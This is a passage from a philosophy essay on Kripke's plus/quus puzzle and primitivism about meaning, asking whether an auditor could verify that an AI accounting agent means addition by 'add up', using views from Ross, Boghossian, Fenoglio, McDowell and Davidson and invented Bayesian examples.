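Ross supports the second premise with an example like Kripke's. A physical process that fits addition also fits some function incompatible with addition, and the two functions might not diverge until after the expected life of the universe. Even an infinite series of outputs would not settle which function the process carries out, because two functions can agree for every even number and differ for odd ones. Ross also imagines a device that could match every output of addition without doing any addition, because it fetches each answer in a sealed envelope from an address and hands the envelope over unopened.

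Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about whether a machine adds. Ross thinks there is such a fact, and that the machine does not add; it only "adds the way puppets walk". He argues that if nothing makes its process addition rather than a rival function, then the process is not addition.

Ross thinks the obvious reply, that people only simulate addition too, has extremely damaging consequences. To deny that anyone adds, a person must have a definite idea of what adding would be, and having that idea is itself the kind of thinking she is denying. Feser adds that if people never reason in a valid form, no argument is valid, including the argument that they never do. He names Daniel Dennett and Bernard Williams as philosophers who nevertheless accept that thought has no fully determinate content.

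Other critics attack the second premise. Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, concludes that Ross has not established that thinking is immaterial. According to Feser, one of Dillard's objections is that Ross has described only a limit on evidence. We may be unable to tell from the physical evidence which function a process computes, but there could still be a fact about it. Feser answers that Kripke's claim was about the facts themselves, because Kripke said that even an omniscient God could not find in them that a speaker meant plus. Dillard also argues from logic gates, the small circuits from which engineers build processors, that an and-gate plainly differs from an or-gate. Feser repeats his answer about malfunction, that whether a circuit is an and-gate or a broken circuit of some other kind depends on what its designer intended.

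Feser (2013) discusses a charge of inconsistency against Ross in an exchange with another critic, Oerter. In the example, a person named Hilda can add, but her physical performance fits quaddition as well as a machine's does. If that does not show that Hilda fails to add, it is hard to see how it could show that the machine fails to. Ross has to answer that there is more to Hilda than her physical performance.

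Brian Leftow suggests that the brain together with its surroundings might determine what the brain alone does not. Feser replies that one can treat the whole physical universe as one large machine and ask the same question about malfunction. If he is right about machines, adding the surroundings would not solve the problem.

Even if both premises are true, it is doubtful that immateriality explains anything. If Hilda's thought is immaterial, it still has to be a thought of addition and not of quaddition, and being immaterial does not make it one or the other. Feser says that Kripke's points about feelings and mental images do not count against Ross, because Ross, like Aristotle and Aquinas, distinguishes images from concepts. But Boghossian considers concepts as well. We can stipulate that the concept PLUS picks out addition and the concept QUUS picks out quaddition, but we then need to know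 what makes it true that Hilda grasps PLUS. If nothing further makes it true, then the primitive fact alone settles what she means. Calling that fact immaterial adds only that it is not wholly physical, and a primitivist who denies supervenience already accepts this of any speaker who has such a fact.

To apply to AI, the argument also needs the premise that what happens inside an AI system is entirely physical. Ross allows that human thinking may need a physical medium and may be impossible without feeling or sense. He rules out machines because, he says, we have no doubt that what happens inside an adding machine or a personal computer is entirely physical. That is reasonable to believe about an adding machine. But someone who thinks an AI system could have primitive meaning facts over and above its circuitry denies that the system is entirely physical, and Ross gives no separate argument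 that it is.

Feser comes closer to supplying a principled reason to exclude computers. On his Aristotelian view, the parts of a living thing belong together by nature, and its ends are its own, whereas people impose a computer's function from outside. Readers who share this view can exclude computers on that basis, but for everyone else the argument again depends on derived intentionality. The waiter's greeting shows that an imposed meaning can coexist with another meaning.

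Ross's proof that he can add does not show that anyone else can. Each person can work through it in her own case and find that she cannot coherently doubt that she has definite thoughts. A language model can print the same argument word for word, but that does not settle whether it has any definite thoughts.

### Conscious experience

Kripke rejected the idea that to mean addition by "plus" is to have an experience with a special quality, because a feeling like a headache would not tell a speaker what to answer. Terence Horgan and George Graham are among the philosophers who think that thoughts involve a different sort of experience. They defend *phenomenal intentionality*, the view that some states are about things in virtue of what it is like to be in them. A headache has no content, so a speaker would have to decide how to apply it. On their view, the experience of thinking that two plus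 two is four has its content intrinsically. If all original intentionality comes from experience in this way, a system without experiences understands nothing, even if it keeps accounts accurately.

This view makes the plus–quus problem a question about experience, which may not make it easier to answer. Boghossian says that having the concept PLUS rather than QUUS has no special quality, and that the two concepts differ only in what they pick out and how they figure in rational belief. If quaddition differs from addition only at numbers too large for the thinker to grasp, her experience would have to distinguish the two functions by their values for those numbers.

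Feser gives examples that show how coarse some experiences are. Most people can picture five trees in a row, but nobody can picture five million trees as distinct from 4,999,999, although the difference between those numbers is clear. Similarly, a mental image of Descartes's thousand-sided figure looks just like an image of one with 1,002 sides. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can reply that experiences of understanding are not images. They may be right, but images are what people most readily notice when they attend to their own thinking, so the evidence for experiences of understanding is more open to dispute.

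A bookkeeper presumably still means addition by "plus" when she is asleep or thinking about lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Crispin Wright's description of such states as having "no distinctive occurrent phenomenology", even though people can usually say straight off what they mean. A defender of the phenomenal view would have to say that her standing understanding depends in some way on the experiences she has, or would have, when she thinks about sums. The same question arises about what the accounting agent means between requests.

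Philip Goff connects this view with the thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. In a 2012 paper, he argues that even complete knowledge of what is going on inside his head would not tell Mary that he experiences plus rather than quus. Physicalists who accept such experiences therefore have to explain their content as well as their existence. By the same argument, an engineer who knew all of a model's weights could not tell from them whether it was conscious or, if it was, which function it was conscious of.

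Being conscious in some way would not be enough for a model to have primitive meaning facts. Feser gives the example of a dog that sees its food. The dog's perception is an experience and is directed at the food, but Feser denies that the dog has concepts, let alone the concept of addition. A model might likewise have simple experiences but no experience of understanding.

A primitivist can also reject experience as a condition for meaning. Boghossian treats content and consciousness as separate problems, and thinks philosophers have underestimated how mysterious content is because they usually worry about consciousness instead. None of his arguments about plus and quus relies on the speaker's having experiences. If meaning facts are basic, anyone who claims that they occur only in conscious minds needs a further argument.

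### Practice and a shared world

Philosophers who explain meaning from within tend to look for its conditions outside the speaker's head. McDowell holds that human beings come to grasp meanings through initiation into a language and its customs. A child is brought up to go on in a certain way and afterwards simply hears what someone is asking, much like Alexander Miller's trained speaker. An AI accounting agent's training also lets it go straight from the instruction to the invoices. It remains to be shown that this training was an initiation into a practice and not just a process that shaped the agent's outputs.

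Claudine Verheggen's condition that a speaker must have interacted with another person and with a world they share develops Davidson's idea of *triangulation*. Suppose a child says "table" whenever there is a table in front of her. The table causes her to say it, but so do the light it reflects and the pattern of activity on her retinas. Her responses alone do not determine which of these she is talking about. When a second person responds to the same thing, and the two also respond to each other, the table is where the two chains of causes meet. Their responses will sometimes disagree, which gives them a use for the idea that one of them is mistaken. This account does not reduce meaning to causes, since having the idea of a mistake already involves thought.

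The early stage of training a language model has only part of this structure. The model learns to predict text that people wrote while talking to one another about tables and invoices, but nobody is talking to the model. The next stage comes closer, because people rate the model's answers and developers use the ratings to change its weights. But feedback can change a system without the system being able to treat it as a correction. Models go through much of what William Child's chimpanzees did, including reward, failed attempts and success with new patterns, but Child's example also depended on the chimpanzees treating actions as correct or incorrect.

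An AI agent seems to complete the triangle when it and a clerk both have access to the same invoice. If the clerk says that the total is wrong because a line is missing, the agent rechecks the invoice and either changes the total or points out that the line is on the next page. Each responds to the invoice and to the other. If triangulation is enough for meaning, it is hard to say what the agent lacks, though a sceptic will ask whether it is responding to the clerk's objection *as* an objection. Triangulation also helps more with "invoices" than with "add up", because the addition function does not cause anything and so cannot be where two causal chains meet, as an invoice can.

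Fenoglio denies that any such exchange gives a model standing in the practice. He draws on Wittgenstein and on Robert Brandom, for whom making an assertion means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. Fenoglio holds that conversation between a person and a language model is asymmetric because only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what follows, and the model's output has significance only if a person takes it up. On his view, a wrong answer from a model is not the model's mistake, since the model never committed itself to anything.

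He adds that none of this depends on how capable a model is. The test he proposes is "positional", meaning it concerns a system's place among those who hold one another to account. No behaviour could satisfy this test, which Fenoglio says is intentional. He leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in that position, so his view does not rule out AI systems altogether.

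Suppose the company lets the agent approve payments up to a limit, requires it to defend any total that a clerk questions, and withdraws its authority after repeated errors. Fenoglio would presumably call this the management of a tool. The agent loses a permission, but nothing is at stake for it, whereas a bookkeeper who loses her authority bears the consequence herself. This difference may be what keeps the agent from being accountable. If so, an artificial system would first need interests of some kind, and changing the company's procedures would not give it any.

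Standing is also separable from understanding. A six-year-old cannot answer for a company's accounts, but she can mean addition by "plus". A diary that nobody reads still means something. Fenoglio can reply that the child is entering the practice and that the diarist already belongs to it. A primitivist can accept all of this about accountability and still ask whether the agent understands its instruction.

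Fenoglio cites experiments by Ashery and colleagues in which conventions emerged among models that talked only to one another. He thinks these conventions are stable patterns that become norms only when people take them up. But a human tribe that had never met an outsider would still have a language. The difference must then be that members of the tribe hold each other to account and models do not, which is the question the experiments were supposed to help answer.

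### Taking an answer to be appropriate

Hannah Ginsborg's account requires less of a speaker. To mean addition by "plus", a speaker must be disposed to give sums and must also take each answer to be appropriate given what she has done before. For example, a child who has learned to count in twos and says "42" after "40" may be unable to state any rule, but he takes 42 to be what belongs there. Ginsborg calls this appropriateness *primitive normativity*, because the child's sense of it does not depend on his first grasping a rule or a meaning. So she explains meaning partly in terms of dispositions and partly in terms of an "ought" that she does not reduce to anything else.

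The accounting agent has the disposition, at least for sums it can handle. It is less clear whether it has the attitude. A high probability for "125" is not enough, since a model also gives a high probability to the next word of a familiar nursery rhyme. A better candidate for the attitude is a tendency to check its answers, withdraw wrong ones and defend correct ones when a clerk mistakenly disputes them. If taking an answer to be appropriate consists in such behaviour, a model could do it. But Ginsborg seems to mean more than this. If the attitude is an awareness that the answer fits, the model may have to be conscious to have it.

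Either way, the child has the attitude only towards answers he can give. He takes 42 to be appropriate after 40, but he has no attitude towards the sum of two numbers too long for him ever to finish reading. Ginsborg's account is therefore a clearer reply to plus and quus as Kripke first defined them than to versions in which the two functions differ only for numbers that long.

If a model had the disposition but lacked the attitude, it would mean nothing by "add up", not even the rival function. When it gave the wrong total of $5, it would be neither adding incorrectly nor correctly following an instruction it had misread.

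### Very different minds

Boghossian's example of Jabba the Hutt counts against any narrow condition on who can mean addition. He finds it obvious that creatures with all sorts of mental equipment could mean it. If he is right, a system need not be made of neurons, learn arithmetic as human children do, or make the kinds of mistakes people make. A model that adds well in one format and badly in another would not be disqualified just because human accountants don't have that weakness.

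Ross uses a similar observation for the opposite purpose. He argues that addition cannot be identical with the turning of gears, because then an electronic calculator could never add, and that it cannot be identical with what happens in the calculator either. Both he and Boghossian conclude that adding does not consist in any particular mechanism. Ross goes on to deny that any mechanism can add, while Boghossian's example does not limit what kinds of things could add.

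Boghossian, however, assumes from the start that Jabba can grasp addition, and he offers no way to tell which strange creatures can. So the example weakens conditions that depend on human biology, but it gives no positive reason to think that a language model means addition. It also doesn't weaken more abstract conditions, such as being conscious or interacting with others about a shared world, since Jabba presumably meets them.

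Each condition would lead an investigator to look for something different:

- **Original intentionality:** content that nobody assigned. A system might, for example, invent a symbol for its own use, apply it consistently and correct its own slips with it, in a way that the intentions of developers and users do not explain.
- **Immaterial thought:** there may be nothing to look for. Engineers can in principle rerun a model with the same weights, input and random numbers and get the same output, which leaves no gap for an immaterial cause to fill.
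- **Conscious experience:** evidence that the system is conscious at all, and then evidence that its experiences vary with what it is thinking about, finely enough to separate addition from its rivals.
- **Practice and a shared world:** the system's history and position. It matters who corrected it and over which shared objects, whether it also corrects them, and whether anyone holds it to account.
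- **Taking an answer to be appropriate:** signs that the system treats its own answers as fitting or not, such as withdrawing a wrong total unprompted or standing by a correct one when a clerk objects.

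## Whether primitivism makes verification impossible in principle

An auditor who wants to find out how the accounting agent understands "add up" can watch what it does and examine its inner workings. If the fact she is after lies beyond both, it may seem that she could go on for ever without reaching it. As an argument, the worry goes like this:

1. Neither a model's behaviour nor its internal structure fixes how it understands an instruction.
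2. All our evidence about a model concerns its behaviour or its internal structure.
3. Evidence that does not fix a fact cannot verify it.
4. Therefore, nobody can verify how a model understands an instruction.

None of the premises is about a particular technique, so if the argument works, better tests and better tools for reading a model's weights will not help.

### Testing the premises

Primitivists who deny that meaning supervenes on physical facts have to accept that behaviour and structure don't determine meaning, but other primitivists don't have to. The premise could also be true for a reason that doesn't threaten verification. If what a speaker means depends partly on her community, as Child thinks, two identical models in different companies might understand "invoice" differently, but an auditor can study the companies as well as the models.

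The argument from out-of-reach numbers does not establish the premise either, because, as Boghossian accepts, it leaves open the possibility that nothing makes the agent mean addition rather than quus-N. In that case, there would be no fact for the auditor to miss.

The premise about our evidence is too narrow, because the auditor can also look at the training data, at who corrected the model and for what, and at how the company uses its totals. A defender of the argument can widen it to say that all our evidence concerns facts stated without notions of meaning, and widen the first premise to match. This is a better argument, but the new premise is controversial. John McDowell thinks we often hear what a person is saying without working it out from anything more basic.

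The third premise sounds right only if "verify" means "prove". If it means "reach well-supported confidence", the premise is false. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a supplier delivered forty boxes of paper. She has a signed delivery note, and a storeman remembers the van. Neither fixes the fact, since people forge signatures and storemen misremember, but together they give her good reason to believe the boxes arrived. On the stricter reading, the argument shows that nobody can prove how a model understands its instruction, but nobody can prove that the paper arrived either.

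It is harder to say whether the argument rules out knowledge. McDowell thinks that if a person knows something, their grounds must rule out its being false. Other philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman, hold that people can know things without being able to answer a sceptic. A company deciding whether to let its agent pay bills can leave this question open, because it needs only well-supported confidence, which the argument has not yet ruled out.

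### When evidence supports a hypothesis

Let M be the hypothesis that the agent understands "add up" as addition, and let E be some evidence, such as the agent correctly totalling a hundred unfamiliar invoices. E supports M if E is more probable given M than given not-M.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before the test, the auditor gives M a probability of 0.5. She thinks that E has a probability of 0.9 if M is true and 0.3 if M is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

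> P(M given E) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

This works even if E does not fix M. But if E were equally probable with or without M, say 0.9 in both cases, the probability of M would stay at 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5.

Support can fall well short of verification. If the auditor's confidence had started at 0.1, the same test would have raised it only to 0.25. Several tests together can provide much stronger support if they are independent. Three independent tests as good as this one would raise her confidence from even odds to 27 to 1, or about 0.96. A second hundred invoices much like the first would not count as an independent test, because a rival reading that survived the first batch would probably survive the second.

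Not-M also covers many different misreadings, and the evidence does not count equally against all of them. The following invented figures divide it into two parts, in a way that keeps the overall probability of E given not-M at 0.3:

| How the agent understands "add up" | Probability before the test | Probability of E on this reading | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| As addition | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
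| As a rival that differs for numbers within reach | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| As a rival that differs only for out-of-reach numbers | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The test raised the probabilities of both addition and the out-of-reach rival. Because the two readings predict the agent's correct totals equally well, addition is still five times as probable as the rival. The probability of addition can therefore never exceed five sixths, or about 0.83, however many totals the agent gets right.

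The impossibility argument is partly right here, because more evidence of this kind will not take the auditor past the ceiling. She needs a reason to give the out-of-reach rival a lower probability at the start, and simplicity is the obvious candidate. Kripke objected to using simplicity because there might be no fact for the hypotheses to be about, but a primitivist believes there is one, so she can appeal to it. She still has to explain why primitive meaning facts should tend to involve simple functions.

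### What each version of primitivism allows

If meaning supervenes on physical facts, the physical facts settle what the agent means, though people may not be able to infer the meaning from them. Similarly, the rules of chess settle whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody has worked out the answer. An auditor with a complete record of the agent's weights and surroundings might have all the facts that settle what the agent means and still not know what it means.

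Supervenience therefore does not give her the probabilities she needs. To infer a meaning from weights or totals, she must have some idea which physical facts go with which meanings. Primitivists share this problem about evidence with anyone who thinks that meaning addition just *is* a physical property but does not know which one.

If meaning does not supervene, support requires a *linking law*, a regularity that connects physical or behavioural facts with meaning facts without reducing one to the other. For example, systems with a certain organisation and history of correction might usually mean addition by their addition sign. David Chalmers, who denies that consciousness supervenes on the physical, proposes similar laws to connect physical processes with experience. A linking law could have exceptions and still make the agent's correct totals more probable given M than given not-M. It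 could do this even though physical duplicates of the agent mean something else in possible worlds with other laws, just as an engineer can predict the load on a bridge even though gravity might have been stronger.

Gasparri thinks that laws cannot help someone who gives up supervenience. He imagines that all the speakers of English hold a Platybat Congress, where they vote unanimously to use "wombat" for platypuses and "platypus" for wombats, then correct the dictionaries and stick to the new usage. It seems obvious that they have changed what the words mean. But if meaning does not supervene on non-semantic facts, "wombat" still refers to wombats in some possible worlds that match the imagined one in all those facts. Gasparri concludes only that we could no longer be confident that the speakers had control over their language. Developers who train a model to use "invoice" in a particular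 way would have the same reason for doubt.

The natural reply is that the laws of our world make the vote effective. Gasparri answers that laws are non-semantic facts, so the duplicate worlds share them and the vote still fails there. The laws of physics are non-semantic, but a linking law mentions meaning, so worlds that match ours in every non-semantic fact need not share it. A primitivist can say that the vote fails in the worlds that lack this law. Gasparri could then fairly ask how anyone knows that our world has it.

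A primitivist who thinks that meaning explains dispositions can also treat an agent's dispositions as evidence of what it means. On Boghossian's view, a woman is disposed to say 125 partly because she means addition. An effect is evidence of its cause when other causes would have been less likely to produce it. Wet streets, for example, are evidence of rain unless street cleaners have just been through.

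But this requires meaning to affect what happens. In 1989 Boghossian called this requirement the greatest difficulty for his own position. Neil reaches for his glass partly because he believes there is wine in it, so the content of his belief seems to be among the causes of his movement. Yet physics appears to explain the movement completely. If the content is not a physical property, it is hard to see how it could also be a cause.

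The difficulty is especially serious for a language model, since engineers can in principle check every step of the arithmetic that produces its outputs. Once the auditor knows all these steps, the model's answers give her no further direct evidence about what it means. They can still be indirect evidence if weights that produce such answers are more common among systems that mean addition, but that correlation is itself a linking law. So a primitivist who accepts that physics is complete needs linking laws even if she also thinks that meaning explains behaviour.

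Finally, someone could hold that meaning facts explain nothing and follow no law. On that view, every observation is as probable given M as given not-M, so the auditor who starts at 0.5 stays there whatever she observes, and the conclusion of the impossibility argument is correct. But the view is hard to accept, because it implies that a bookkeeper's sincere statement that she means addition would be no more likely if she did than if she meant quus-N, since making the statement is also behavior.

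### The calibration objection

All of this assumes figures like 0.9 and 0.3, and a critic can ask where they come from. A laboratory developing a blood test for a disease learns how often the test is positive in people with and without the disease by trying it on patients whose diagnosis doctors have confirmed in some other way, such as by biopsy, and on people who don't have the disease. Nobody can do this for meaning, because there is no sample of systems that people have observed to mean addition, against which to compare correct totals or patterns in the weights. Any check proposed for identifying such systems would be another sign that needs to be calibrated.

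This is the strongest objection to the reply about support. Someone who raises it can accept that evidence need not be proof while denying that anyone could learn which observations are evidence.

Gilbert Ryle made a similar objection in 1949 to the idea that we infer the existence of other people's minds by analogy with our own. One complaint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005) explains, was that nobody could ever check the conclusion. The usual reply is that scientists accept many conclusions they cannot check directly. Critics can say that the obstacle in science is only practical, while checking another person's mind directly is logically impossible. But it is unclear why this difference should make the evidence weaker.

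Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson add that a direct check could refute a conclusion as well as confirm it, and that these two possibilities cancel out. Suppose the auditor's confidence is 0.75, as above, and she hears that a perfect test of meaning will be available tomorrow. She expects the test to raise her confidence to 1 with probability 0.75 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.25, which averages to the 0.75 she already has. So neither the mere availability of a check nor its absence gives her a reason to change her mind today.

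That is a good answer for someone who already has reasonable probabilities, but it does not explain how she got them. Ryle's other complaint was closer to the calibration objection. He held that an argument by analogy must start from a correlation that someone has established independently. The Encyclopedia's reply is that each of us has such a correlation. I can compare what I do with what I think and feel, and a bookkeeper can compare her answers with what she means by "plus".

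This presupposes that she knows what she means. Kripke thought such knowledge would be mysterious if meaning were a primitive state with no distinctive feeling. Boghossian replies that people can be aware of mental states that do not differ in feeling. When we look at the duck-rabbit drawing, he holds, the experience feels the same whether we see a duck or a rabbit, but we know at once which we are seeing. He also thinks reductionists are worse off. If what she means consists in her dispositions, it seems she would have to infer it from evidence about herself, and people do not usually know their own minds that way. His examples make self-knowledge less puzzling but do not explain it, and he admits that nobody has a satisfactory account.

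Even if the bookkeeper does know, she has calibrated the signs on one speaker, who is human.

One could also answer the critic by denying that scientists always calibrate signs one at a time. Nobody compared tracks in a detector with electrons seen by some other means. Physicists accepted electrons because a theory that included them predicted a great deal that other theories did not. Perhaps a theory of what systems mean could earn acceptance as a whole in the same way. But electrons have effects, so a theory that leaves them out makes worse predictions. If physics already accounts for everything the agent does, adding a linking law predicts no further observation. The comparison with electrons therefore works best for primitivists who think that meaning affects behaviour, and they face Boghossian's difficulty about causes.

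### Knowing what other people mean

The calibration objection applies to people as well as machines. Nobody has ever observed what another person means and checked it against her words. If verification required such a check, a clerk could not know that her manager wants the sum when he asks for the total, and nobody could understand the objection from hearing a philosopher explain it. Most people will conclude that the objection contains a mistake, even if they cannot identify it.

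Gasparri uses the same consequence for another purpose. He describes a world that matches ours in every non-semantic respect, except that in place of English it has Zenglish, whose words mean nothing. Its speakers argue, publish dictionaries and mistakenly insist that "triangle" refers to triangles. Suppose a perfect reasoner tried to work out what the words mean in each world from all the non-semantic facts. She would start from the same facts both times, so she would reach the same conclusion, and in one world it would be wrong. Gasparri infers that if meaning does not supervene on non-semantic facts, we cannot rule out that we speak Zenglish. He considers this a good reason to accept supervenience.

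He says people can answer the corresponding worry about consciousness, because each of us can tell by introspection that we are having experiences. He does not think introspection helps with meaning, though someone who accepts Boghossian's point about the duck and the rabbit might disagree.

Anyone who is sure that people know what others mean must reject the impossibility argument, whether or not she accepts Gasparri's reasoning. If she agrees with him that meaning supervenes on non-semantic facts, she must reject the argument's widened first premise. If she instead holds that people can have such knowledge without supervenience, she must reject the third.

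The second option is more plausible than Gasparri allows. A perfect reasoner who draws probable conclusions as well as deductive ones will sometimes be wrong in worlds designed to mislead her. By construction, no non-semantic evidence favours English over Zenglish. Similarly, no evidence favours an old universe over one that began five minutes ago complete with fossils and memories. People give the recent-universe hypothesis a tiny probability from the start, and they can do the same with Zenglish.

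They may not be able to treat an AI system the same way. The newer *Other Minds* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "thin" doubts about what someone is thinking on some occasion from "thick" doubts about whether other people have minds at all. Everyone has thin doubts, but hardly anyone has thick ones outside philosophy. Thick doubts about the accounting agent, however, are ordinary. A sensible clerk might wonder whether it understands anything while taking for granted that her manager does.

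The comparison with other people shows that calibration is not always necessary, but it doesn't show that we have equally good grounds for judging what AI systems mean as we do for people. Whether we do depends on how we know what people mean, which philosophers disagree about. According to the older entry, no solution can plausibly claim majority support.

### Best explanation and one's own case

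The most widely accepted view is that we attribute thoughts to people because their thoughts best explain what they do. If a clerk's colleague always produces the sum, corrects her own slips and objects to wrong totals, the clerk can explain this very well by saying that the colleague means addition. Robert Pargetter, who defended this view in 1984, considered some alternatives, such as that God works other people like puppets or that I alone have mental states that cause my behaviour, but they are all very implausible.

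An argument of this form applies to AI better than the others do, because it does not require the other party to resemble us. Pargetter thought it could show that other species have minds, including species that think and feel quite differently from us. It could in principle show that a machine has one.

The evidence that a language model means addition is weaker because the alternatives explain it better. The model learns from vast amounts of text by people who did mean addition, and its developers reward it for answers that people would approve of, so we would expect it to talk about sums as people do whether or not it means anything. Suppose that, in the invented example, this raises the probability of the evidence given not-M from 0.3 to 0.7. The auditor would then move from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.80, or about 0.56, instead of 0.75, so she would still have some support. Training also does not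 rule out understanding. A bookkeeper's schooling explains why she gives sums partly by explaining how she came to mean addition.

Andrew Melnyk argues that behaviour alone is not enough and that we must also draw on our own case. Pain is the clearest example, since nobody could learn what it is like from other people's behaviour. Our own case may matter less for addition. If Boghossian is right that having the concept of addition involves no distinctive feeling, then there is nothing about having it that we could know only by feeling it. Those who think understanding is a kind of experience will side with Melnyk.

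But one's own case also helps with out-of-reach rivals. The bookkeeper's behaviour does not distinguish addition from quus-N, but according to the primitivist she means addition and knows that she does. If her colleague has the same kind of brain and upbringing, it would be strange if he meant quus-N. So she has a reason to give the out-of-reach rival a low initial probability, which she could never have got from his answers.

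The reasoning is sound only if it goes from causes to effects. In Hyslop's view, we may assume that similar causes have similar effects, but not that similar behaviour has similar mental causes, because someone else's behaviour might have a purely physical cause. On his version of the argument, my brain states produce my mental states, so similar brain states in other people will produce similar mental states in them. A primitivist can say much the same about meaning if linking laws connect meaning with the brain. But the agent has no brain, so the step from my case to its would have to rely on some more abstract similarity between neurons and weights, and nobody knows which similarities matter.

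Observing many humans in whom meaning and behaviour go together does not establish that they go together in machines. A. J. Ayer appealed to something like this range of observations to avoid the charge that the argument generalises from a single example. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, his observations would support only the claim that *many instances* of such behaviour come with mental states. Some bodies might still behave this way without ever having mental states. That possibility is far-fetched for humans, but machines might be such bodies.

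### Hearing what someone means

McDowell denies that understanding other people begins with inference. He thinks we can perceive in someone's face or behaviour that he is in pain. Similarly, when a manager asks for the total, a clerk who speaks his language hears what he is asking for, without first hearing a noise and forming a theory about it. *Knowledge of Others' Minds* (Gomes 2017) describes the underlying dispute as whether such knowledge rests on perception or on evidence. If it rests on perception, the demand to calibrate the evidence is misplaced.

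People sometimes misjudge others' states of mind. McDowell explains this by saying that behaviour either expresses a state of mind or merely seems to express one. An actor's groans only seem to express pain. But when a person is in pain and shows it, an observer can see that he is in pain. She does not experience the pain itself, but the behaviour she sees expresses it, and someone who was not in pain could not have shown that same behaviour. Our ability to perceive such things is fallible, as eyesight is, but McDowell thinks it does not follow that we lack knowledge when it works.

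When the agent writes "The total is $4,210", a clerk still reads that as a statement about money rather than a string of marks. Reading it any other way would take some effort.

The auditor's experience would be the same if the agent meant nothing. McDowell's account describes what she would know if the agent's words did express an understanding of the invoices. She wants to find out whether they do, and she cannot settle that by noticing how natural it feels to read them that way. This is less of a problem with people, because the thick doubt does not seriously arise. McDowell also ties understanding to membership of a linguistic community, which he describes as a "meeting of minds" and not just a match in outward behaviour. Boghossian says he does not understand the remark. However we take it, everyone agrees that a language model has achieved a match in outward behaviour, but not that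 it has achieved anything more.

Dretske's account of perception is less demanding. He thinks a woman can see that her husband Tom is angry, although she cannot see his anger, if Tom would not look like that to her unless he were angry. She knows him well, and a stranger might not be able to tell. Similarly, a clerk who had worked with the agent for years might see which of two readings it had adopted. But Dretske thinks Tom's wife presupposes that Tom has a mind, and he does not claim that she knows it. So on his view, the clerk could at best know *how* the agent understands "add up", on the presupposition that it understands anything.

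Another view, midway between perception and inference, is that behaviour is a *criterion* of a mental state. Scratching, for example, is evidence of itching because the concept of itching links the two, not because anyone has measured how often they occur together. If using a sign correctly is likewise a criterion of understanding it, then nobody needs to measure how reliably correct use indicates understanding before counting it as evidence. Crispin Wright thinks a person may reasonably make a claim when the usual criteria for it are present and she knows of nothing that counts against it. A primitivist can accept this, since a conceptual link between use and meaning need not reduce one to the other. But a language model learned to produce these signs by copying people, which arguably counts against the claim that it understands them.

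### Interpretation under charity

Donald Davidson asked how someone could learn to understand a language without a dictionary or translator. His interpreter observes which sentences the speakers accept and in what circumstances. She cannot work out what they mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean, so she relies on *charity*, the assumption that they are mostly consistent and mostly right about the things around them. If they say a certain word whenever it rains, she tries interpreting it as "rain" rather than supposing that it means "sunshine" and that they are always wrong about the weather.

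Primitivists can use this method. Boghossian points out that a theory of interpretation does not need to reduce meaning to anything, because its aim is to state the principles by which we already succeed in understanding one another. Some philosophers do use it reductively. For example, Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, develops the view that the best semantic theory of a language fixes what its expressions mean. The best interpretation could not be wrong on that view, but it could be for a primitivist, who treats charity only as a way of finding out about facts about meaning that do not depend on it.

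Of the three accounts, Davidson's requires the least similarity between interpreter and speaker. They do not need the same kind of brain, and they can mean different things by their words as long as each can make sense of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this second point among the ways Davidson's view differs from views that tie meaning to a community. His account suits an auditor who is looking for misunderstandings. If the agent always writes "gross" beside amounts that exclude tax, she could assume that it means gross and is wrong every time. Charity suggests instead that it uses "gross" for net amounts and is nearly always right, and the company will want to know about this difference in usage.

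Charity can also be too generous to a system that has made mistakes. The agent that leaves out credit notes is always right if by "invoices" it means only bills with a positive amount. Before deciding, an interpreter has to look at what else the agent does, such as whether it calls credit notes invoices in other contexts. Such evidence doesn't help her choose between adding and quus-N, because the agent is equally right and equally consistent on either interpretation. She will have to fall back on simplicity or on what she means herself.

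More seriously, charity assumes that the system being interpreted has beliefs. Davidson thought that anything with beliefs must have mostly true ones, but this doesn't show which systems have beliefs. Stabler's wire, for example, fails after 57 pulses. Boghossian defines a function called Bent, which returns any number below 58 unchanged and returns 0 for the rest. The wire eventually makes a mistake if we interpret it as computing the identity function, but never does if we interpret it as computing Bent. Charity therefore favours Bent, even though nobody supposes that the wire believes anything about either function.

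Melnyk suggests that a complete answer to the problem of other minds may have to combine several approaches. For people, they combine easily. Analogy gives us confidence that there is something to interpret, and interpretation tells us what it is. An auditor of the agent, however, might be 90 per cent confident that if it means anything by "add up", it means addition, but only 50 per cent confident that it means anything. She could then be at most 45 per cent confident that it understands the instruction as the company intended. Finding out whether there is anything to interpret could raise that figure much more than improving her interpretation could.

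## What behaviour shows about how a model reads an instruction

Suppose the auditor assumes that the accounting agent means something by "add up" and asks only which function it means. Tests can do a good deal to answer that question. The agent's job is realistic. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's example of high-volume work for its GPT-6.1 Terra model is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software.

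### What tests can exclude

The auditor sorts invoices into ten bands by size. The lowest band holds bills under $100, and the upper limit rises tenfold with each band, so the top one runs from $10 billion to $100 billion. To use invented numbers again, she starts out 90 per cent confident that the agent adds. She divides the other 10 per cent equally among the bands, giving 1 per cent to the rival readings that first differ from addition in each band.

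The agent then gives correct totals in the six lowest bands, the last of which includes the $1.2 million bill. That excludes the rivals that depart in those bands and leaves four bands' worth. If it also passes in the next three bands, only one band's worth remains:

> Probability of a rival after six bands = 0.04 / (0.90 + 0.04) = 4.3%
>
> Probability of a rival after nine bands = 0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01) = 1.1%

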